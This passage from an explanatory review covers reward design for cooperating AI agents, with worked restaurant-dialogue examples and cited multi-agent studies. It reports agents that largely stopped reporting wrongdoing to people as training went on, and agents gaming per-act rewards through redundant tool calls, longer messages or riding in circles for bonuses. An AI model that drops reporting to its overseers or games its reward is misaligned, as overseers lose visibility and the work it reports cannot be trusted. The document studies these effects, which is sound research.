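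Zarov and colleagues also had the trained agents play games in which each player had its own payoff. In a public goods game, each player can keep its money or contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Average contributions were 49% at training step 50, rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and finished at 51%. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

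In a stag hunt, eight players each choose between a small certain reward and a larger one that they get only if at least six of them choose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents' reasoning referred more often to the safety of the certain reward, but it didn't become more selfish. When teams competed, agents became less spiteful, and the share of tokens (the game's money) that they spent against the other team fell from 56% to between 10% and 12%. But they kept much of what they no longer spent this way or gave it to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

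Training on a collective reward therefore didn't produce a general habit of cooperation. That isn't surprising, because these games brought back the conflict of interest that the shared reward had removed. It is less clear whether the collective reward caused the changes. The results begin at step 50 and include no comparable model trained alone, so any kind of reinforcement learning might have produced the same changes.

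### Interests the reward doesn't count

Three further tests concerned people outside the group. In one, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, engineers were under pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack to pass an evaluation. Zarov and colleagues ran each test 30 times at each of ten points in training and recorded whether the agents did the harmful act and whether they reported the problem to people.

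| Test | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did it | every run | 7% of runs or less | 7% of runs or less |
| False safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

The agents kept refusing to do harm, but in two of the three tests they almost stopped telling anyone about it. They usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack test, agents considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, then in 90% and finally in 70%. In the third test, which involved a false safety report, the rate at which agents reported the problem fell and then largely recovered, and the difference between the first and last rates isn't statistically significant.

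Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. The collective reward may not have caused the decline, since agents working alone also report wrongdoing less often when their tasks are more complex and they have other options.

The suspicion fits the general rule for helping acts. Reporting a problem takes time and benefits people whose interests the reward doesn't include. For the group, Δp is zero and c is positive, even though every member has the same reward. Refusing to do harm may have lasted because it often requires no extra act, though it could equally have been a stronger habit from earlier training.

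The restaurant agents could have the same problem. Suppose their shared reward depends only on whether the seeker gets a suitable table. The provider might raise that reward by booking tables at three restaurants and letting the seeker decide at the last minute. Two restaurants would then have empty tables, and they might have turned other customers away. The two agents would be cooperating perfectly with each other, and more training would make them better at helping the seeker in ways that harm others.

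A designer can add a penalty for cancelled bookings, and Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to people. Each addition makes the shared reward reflect someone else's interests, but only interests the designer has thought of and can measure.

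## How can agents keep separate rewards and still gain from helping?

Agents gain from helping when they share a reward, but both get the same score even when only one made a mistake. A designer may prefer separate rewards, so that a seeker that leaves out a constraint scores lower than a provider that did its own part well. Separate rewards can still favour helping if each agent's reward depends on its own part and also on either the joint result or the act of helping.

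### Adding the joint score to each agent's own

The simplest change adds part of the joint score, G, to each agent's own score:

Rᵢ = (own score)ᵢ + w · G

In the worked example, the provider then earns 20 + 6.7w if it offers a restaurant at once and 17 + 17w if it first asks for the area, so asking first earns more when w is above about 0.29. The seeker earns 20 if it gives up after a wrong offer and 19 + 15w if it repeats "north", so repeating earns more when w is above about 0.07. With a weight of 0.2 for both, the seeker would repeat itself but the provider wouldn't ask.

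In the terms of the general rule, an agent with this mixed reward gains from helping if

(Δq + w · Δp) · V > (1 + w) · c

The larger w is, the closer this rule comes to having the agent help whenever the pair gains. At smaller weights, the agent skips acts that help the pair only a little. Suppose 80% of the matching restaurants are in the north. An immediate offer then earns an average joint score of 16 and a question earns 17, so the provider asks only if w is above 3, but the pair loses only one point if it doesn't ask. With a w of 1, the provider skips only questions that would add less than 3 points to the joint score.

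Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, studied a close relative of w. They add a share α of the total of all players' payoffs to each player's own payoff, pᵢ:

rᵢ = pᵢ + α · (p₁ + … + pₙ)

The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer calculate it by dividing a player's gain from leaving that outcome by the resulting loss in the total. The provider's threshold of 3/10.3 is the same kind of ratio.

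Their measure, the selfishness level, applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma that the two restaurant agents faced over many conversations. If both agents help, their own scores add up to 35. If the provider stops asking, it gains 1.5 points and the total falls by 8, a ratio of 0.19. If the seeker stops repeating itself, it gains 0.5 points and the total falls by 7, a ratio of 0.07. The selfishness level is the larger ratio, 0.19.

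Some games have an infinite selfishness level, so no share of the total is enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which players choose how much of a common resource to use. At the best outcome, a player can gain noticeably by taking slightly more, while the total barely falls, so the ratio of the player's gain to the loss in the total has no upper limit. A provider that can only ask or not ask doesn't have this problem.

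However, the total of the agents' own scores can be higher when the conversation fails. Suppose the program compares the provider's offer with the provider's own record, and the provider has misheard "north". If the seeker gives up, each agent scores 20 by its own measure, for a total of 40, but the seeker has the wrong restaurant. If the seeker repeats "north", each scores 19, for a total of 38. A share of the total, whatever its size, would therefore give the seeker no reason to repeat "north". The joint score would give it a reason, because the program computes that score from the seeker's actual goal.

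### A dialogue system with role and global rewards

In *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020) trained agents on a mixture of this kind in a harder task. They used MultiWOZ, a set of 10,483 conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. One goal can involve several services, and an agent can perform several acts per turn. The agents exchanged dialogue acts directly, without language models.

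| Reward | Who receives it | During the dialogue | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reward | Provider | −5 for an empty turn, −1 for answering a request late | 20 if it met everything the seeker had described, otherwise −5 |
| User reward | Seeker | −5 for an empty turn, −1 for requesting information before stating all its constraints | 20 if it stated all its constraints and requests, otherwise −5 |
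| Global reward | Both | −1 per turn, 5 for each completed part of the goal | 20 if the seeker's true goal was met, otherwise −5 |

The end-of-dialogue terms in the first two rows are the two kinds of subjective success. The role rewards don't give the provider points for asking about a constraint or the seeker points for repeating one, so most of the incentive to help has to come from the global reward. With these amounts, the provider in the worked example would get 20 points from its role reward for making an offer immediately and 17.5 for asking first. Adding the global reward brings the totals to 25 for the immediate offer and 38.5 for asking first, counting only the penalty for the extra turn.

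Takanobu and colleagues also kept the rewards apart when estimating how well a dialogue was going. During training, three value estimates predict the future reward of each kind:

V_S(provider's situation), V_U(seeker's situation), V_G(both situations)

After each step, the program calculates an advantage for each kind of reward, which measures whether things have turned out better than expected:

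A = r + γ · V(next situation) − V(current situation)

It then adjusts each policy by its own advantage plus the global one:

provider: ∇ log π(a|s) · (A_S + A_G)

seeker: ∇ log μ(a|s) · (A_U + A_G)

Here π and μ are the two policies, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the chosen act, a, more likely. The policy moves in that direction if the sum in brackets is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

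Suppose the provider in the worked example asks for the area and only the global reward includes the turn penalty. Its expected role reward falls from 20 to 18, so A_S is −2. The expected reward for joint success rises from 6.7 to 18, and the turn penalty subtracts 1, so A_G is 10.3. The sum is 8.3, so training makes the question more likely even though asking lowers the provider's role reward.

All the agents first learned by copying human dialogues. Takanobu and colleagues then trained them in different ways and tested each pair on 1,000 goals.

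| Training after copying | Reward for each agent | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 49.7% |
| Separate learners, each with a fixed partner | own role + global | 58.7% |
| Both together, one value estimate | both roles + global | 66.6% |
| Both together, three value estimates | own role + global | 70.1% |

The separately trained agents had practised only with partners that copied human dialogues, and they first met each other in the test. Training only the seeker and leaving the provider unchanged gave 60.2%, slightly more than pairing the two separately trained agents. The pair's lower score is therefore probably due more to unfamiliar partners than to their rewards.

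The last two rows give a closer comparison between shared and separate rewards. In the third row, both agents learned from the same sum, which included the partner's role reward, while in the fourth, each agent's reward left it out. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, a little under two standard errors for tests of this size. The two rows also differ in the number of value estimates.

The advantage was clearer when Takanobu and colleagues tested the agents with rule-based partners. The seeker from the full method succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the one trained on the sum. For the providers, the figures were 87.7% and 86.4%. Agents trained on separate rewards can therefore work well with partners they didn't train with, at least when those rewards include the joint result.

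Every agent trained by reinforcement learning received the global reward, so the experiment didn't test role rewards alone. Takanobu and colleagues describe the 2019 restaurant agents as having completely separate rewards, but the main reward in that study also included joint success. The side experiment is still the closer test of removing joint success from the reward.

There is also no general method for choosing w. Zhang found that larger training systems for teams of language models usually combine local and global rewards, and that designers had set the weights by hand in every combination reviewed. In the restaurant example, the threshold is easy to calculate because the chances of success are known. A designer who doesn't know them would have to try several weights and see whether the agents help.

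### Paying for the helping act

A designer can also give an agent points for the act of helping. In the worked example, a bonus of more than 3 points for a question would make the provider ask, and a bonus of more than 1 point for a repeated constraint would make the seeker repeat "north". The sharing bonus for language-model agents was a bonus of this kind.

In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) tried this with JOUST, a system whose agents converse in ordinary sentences about the services in MultiWOZ. After learning to imitate human dialogues, the agents were trained with one of two kinds of reward. They shared the dialogue-level reward, which depended on whether the dialogue succeeded and included a small penalty for each turn. With turn-level rewards, each agent had its own.

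Under the turn-level rewards, the provider earned points when it

- requested information it had not requested before,
- successfully offered a restaurant or other item, or
- correctly answered all the seeker's additional questions.

The seeker earned points for giving new information, asking something new about an item, or correctly answering the provider's question. An agent that did none of these in a turn received a penalty. Each act got credit only from the reward for its own turn, so a new question earned points whether or not the answer led to a better offer.

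On 1,000 test goals, pairs of agents trained only to imitate people succeeded 58.02% of the time. Training both agents with rewards raised this to 71.57% with the shared dialogue-level reward and 73.04% with the turn-level rewards. The 1.47-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The provider offered an item that matched the goal in 82.83% of dialogues with the shared reward and 86.49% with the turn-level rewards, which is somewhat stronger evidence for the turn-level rewards.

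The results suggest that rewarding individual acts can work about as well as sharing a reward for success, but the designer has to know in advance which acts will be useful. Taken literally, the rules reward a provider for asking about the price range for the first time, even if the seeker has already said "cheap". They don't reward it for asking "Did you say north?" after an earlier question about the area, although confirming a doubtful answer may keep the conversation from failing.

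The seeker's rules could discourage it from repeating "north" after a wrong offer, which is one of the acts that disappeared in 2019. Repeating it gives no new information and may receive a penalty. The seeker can still earn points for saying "north" if the provider asks for the area. The provider earns points for that question too, but only the first time it asks. If it mishears the answer, neither agent has a direct reason to try again.

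Tseng and colleagues counted repeated information as an error. In tests where the agents adapted to a new type of service, reinforcement learning reduced the seeker's rate of repetition from 10.12% to 1.47%, and its rate of failing to answer the provider's questions from 47.27% to 32.60%. People comparing dialogues from before and after reinforcement learning found the later ones more natural and efficient 79% of the time, so many of the lost repeats were probably unhelpful. However, the count doesn't separate these from repeats that would have corrected a mistake.

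On human dialogues, JOUST's record of what the seeker wanted was completely right only about 45% of the time. The turn-level version succeeded on 73.5% of these dialogues using its own record and on 86.7% when given the correct one. The human turns were fixed, so the seeker couldn't repeat a constraint that the system had missed. In a live conversation, a well-timed repeat might recover some of the difference.

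A better rule would reward the seeker for repeating a constraint only when the provider's record lacks it. The training program can check this because it can access both the goal and the record. Liu and Lane's reward already has this effect, since both agents receive it whenever the provider's estimate of the goal improves. Takanobu and colleagues addressed part of the problem by giving the seeker a signal that shows where the provider's response conflicts with the seeker's constraints. The seeker needs to know that an offer is wrong before it can choose a useful constraint to repeat.

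Paying for acts can also encourage agents to perform them for no purpose. Zhang describes language-model agents that make redundant tool calls when each successful call earns a reward, and agents that write longer messages when a judge scores the messages. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct other agents, it used

reward = task result + λ₁ · parallel work + λ₂ · finished subtasks

and lowered λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The early bonuses encouraged the model to try dividing up the work, and the final reward depended only on the task. A restaurant designer could phase out a bonus for questions in the same way, but if the remaining reward was the provider's own measure, the provider would have a reason to stop asking again.

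### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A payment for questions doesn't depend on whether a particular question helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed one that does in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). They compare the joint score with what it would have been without the agent's act:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i's act)

Here z stands for everything the agents do. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Later work usually calls it a difference reward.

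For the restaurant provider, "without the act" can mean offering a restaurant at once. Asking then earns 17 − 6.7 = 10.3 points, and an immediate offer earns 0. For the seeker, it can mean giving up, in which case repeating "north" earns 15 − 0 = 15 points. With these comparisons, both agents gain from helping, although neither receives the other's reward.

The subtraction doesn't change which act is best for the pair. The comparison score, 6.7, is the same whether the provider asks or not, so it cancels when the two acts are compared:

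D(ask) − D(offer) = (17 − 6.7) − (6.7 − 6.7) = 10.3 = G(ask) − G(offer)

Any act that raises the provider's difference reward therefore raises the joint score by the same amount, as long as the partner's behaviour doesn't change. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a reward aligned in this way "factored".

A difference reward also depends on what the partner will do. With a seeker that always says "north" after a wrong offer, guessing has a joint score of 18 and asking has 17, so asking earns −1. A fixed bonus of 5 points would still make the provider ask. The difference reward discourages asking, because this seeker will correct a wrong offer without being asked.

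The main advantage over a shared reward appears in large groups. Suppose a hundred pairs of restaurant agents all receive the total score of their conversations. One provider's question adds 10.3 points on average, but if the other 99 pairs succeed half the time, chance in their conversations shifts the total by about 100 points in either direction. The provider would need about 750 attempts with the question and 750 without it for the difference in average total to reach twice its standard error. If the subtraction removes the other conversations' scores, the provider would need about five of each.

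*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* gives this reduction in noise as the reason for using the method. The paper tests it on the bar problem, in which each agent chooses when to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. A single restaurant conversation has only two agents, so there is less noise to remove and less benefit from a difference reward.

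*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* notes that designers can replace doing nothing in the comparison with either another fixed act or the average result over the acts the agent might have chosen. If the provider asks 30% of the time, its average joint score is 0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 6.7 = 9.8. Asking then earns a reward of 7.2 and an immediate offer earns −3.1. The gap is still 10.3, but the average takes more work to calculate.

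Difference rewards don't always add up to the joint score. If a conversation succeeds only because the provider asks and the seeker answers, each can get credit for the whole improvement. If two agents post the same warning, each may get no reward because the other's warning would have been enough. This is correct if only one of them stops posting, but if both stop, the group loses the warning.

A more practical difficulty is that G(z without i's act) is the score of a conversation that never took place. In a simulation, the program can return to the moment before the question, make the provider offer a restaurant instead, and replay the rest of the conversation. It may have to do this many times for each act being scored, to average out random errors in hearing. With a human seeker, it can't replay the conversation and has to estimate the result. Some problems allow a direct calculation,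 but Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the method requires knowledge of the reward function or of all the agents' acts.

### Counterfactual credit for language models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, used a difference reward to train pairs of language models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. To find the Thinker's contribution, the program has the Solver answer the same problem alone:

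Δ = (score together) − (score of the Solver alone)

The Thinker receives positive credit when the pair gets the answer right and the Solver alone gets it wrong. Its credit is zero when the pair and the Solver alone are both right, and negative when the Solver would have done better alone. With a shared reward, the Thinker would receive full credit for every correct answer, including those the Solver could have found alone.

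The method treats the two roles differently because there is no answer to score without the Solver. Li and colleagues therefore reward the Solver for a combination of how well it does with the Thinker and how well it does alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests for this method and for a shared reward, both using the learning algorithm GRPO.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared | AMC23, counterfactual |
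|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Counterfactual credit did better on MATH500 with all four models, but only by one to two points. On AMC23 it did better with three of them but much worse with Qwen2.5 7B, scoring 45.0% instead of 57.5%. AMC23 has just 40 problems, so that gap is five answers. Across all the tests with GRPO, counterfactual credit did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. With another algorithm, GSPO, and pairs built from a single model, it did better in four comparisons, worse in three and the same in three.

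Li and colleagues trained each version once and gave the counterfactual method extra computation to score the Solver alone. The results are therefore encouraging for individual credit but don't establish that it beats a shared reward. The gains may be small partly because GRPO already compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, which removes much of the effect of problem difficulty. Subtracting the result of one more Solver attempt can also add noise.

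The Thinker also contributed little. When Li and colleagues removed it from three of the trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points. A Solver that can do most problems alone needs little help, whereas a restaurant provider can learn the seeker's area only from the seeker. A dialogue would be a better test of counterfactual credit, but the method would have to assign credit to individual messages. In Zhang's collection of 84 works up to May 2026, only one method estimated what would have happened without a particular message.

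Li and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. A check of the final answer supplies most of the reward, and the ratings shift it slightly towards one agent or the other. This avoids having the Solver work alone, but it depends on the agents judging their contributions fairly. This method also did better than a shared reward on some tests and worse on others.

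### Rewards that speed up learning and then cancel out

Reward shaping adds small extra rewards, which can help agents discover a helping act that already increases their own reward, but can also change what the agents are trying to do. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for progress towards the goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

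The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number, Φ(s), for how promising it looks. This number is the potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to the next situation, s′, is

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount on later rewards that the agent uses in learning. An agent that moves to a better situation gains points, and one that moves back loses them. A cyclist who rides in a circle ends up with nothing extra.

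Suppose γ is 1 and the potential in the restaurant task is 5 points for every constraint the provider has recorded correctly, and 0 once the conversation is over. The provider knows "cheap" and "Italian", so the potential is 10. If it asks for the area and records "north", the potential rises to 15 and the provider immediately gains 5. When the conversation ends, the potential drops from 15 to 0 and the provider loses 15, so its total from shaping is −10. If it had offered a restaurant at once, the potential would have dropped from 10 to 0, and the total would also have been −10.

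| Provider's act | Own score | Extra reward during the conversation | Extra reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers at once | 20 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Asks and records "north" | 17 | +5 | −15 | 7 |

Asking still earns 3 points less. The score of 17 is an average that includes conversations in which the provider mishears, but the extra rewards add up to −10 in those conversations too. Changing the potential to 50 points per constraint would make the immediate gain ten times as large, but the loss at the end would still cancel it.

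This happens with any potential, because each situation's number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a whole conversation, everything cancels except the starting potential:

total with shaping = total without shaping − Φ(starting situation)

The agent can't change the starting situation, so its best policy stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learning agents. If the others keep their policies, shaping shifts an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it chooses, so it neither creates nor removes an equilibrium. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the same for agents with separate rewards. They also proved that no other kind of extra reward based on changes in the situation can guarantee this in every game.

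Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents find. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky route, the two agents earn 10 if they then choose the same act and lose 10 if they don't. Agents without shaping reached the best result in 72% of 100 runs. That rose to 100% with a potential that favoured coordination and fell to zero with one that favoured choosing different acts. In the latter case, the agents took the safe route, which is also an equilibrium.

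Devlin and Kudenko then gave the agents a bonus of 30 points for reaching the situation where their acts differed, and didn't take it back. Those agents learned to choose different acts, even though doing so lost them 10 points in the original game. A bonus that isn't taken back can therefore create a new incentive, but it may be the wrong one.

This makes potential-based shaping useful for agents like the supplier in the kitchen, which seems to have had a reason to help that it hadn't discovered. Shaping could also help a provider and seeker with a shared reward if the provider doesn't ask because the seeker hasn't learned to answer. An immediate reward for each correctly recorded constraint would reward both agents for progress before they completed a whole conversation. Shaping can't help a provider if asking lowers its total reward under its own measure. The designer would first have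 to change that measure, for instance by adding the joint score with a weight of 0.5, and could then use shaping to speed up learning.

Liu and Lane's reward looks similar, but the agents keep their points at the end, so they have a lasting reason to improve the provider's estimate of the goal.

Researchers still use potentials to speed up learning without changing the objective. *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much each agent contributes to a group and puts these estimates into a potential, which can change during training. *ARMS* (2026) automatically creates shaping rewards for groups that rarely receive any other reward, and reports that the additional exploration makes agents less likely to settle on poor behaviour. The potential in *MARS-RA* and a difference reward both use an agent's contribution, but a difference reward replaces the agent's own measure and can make helping worthwhile,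 while the potential leaves the agent's original incentives in place.
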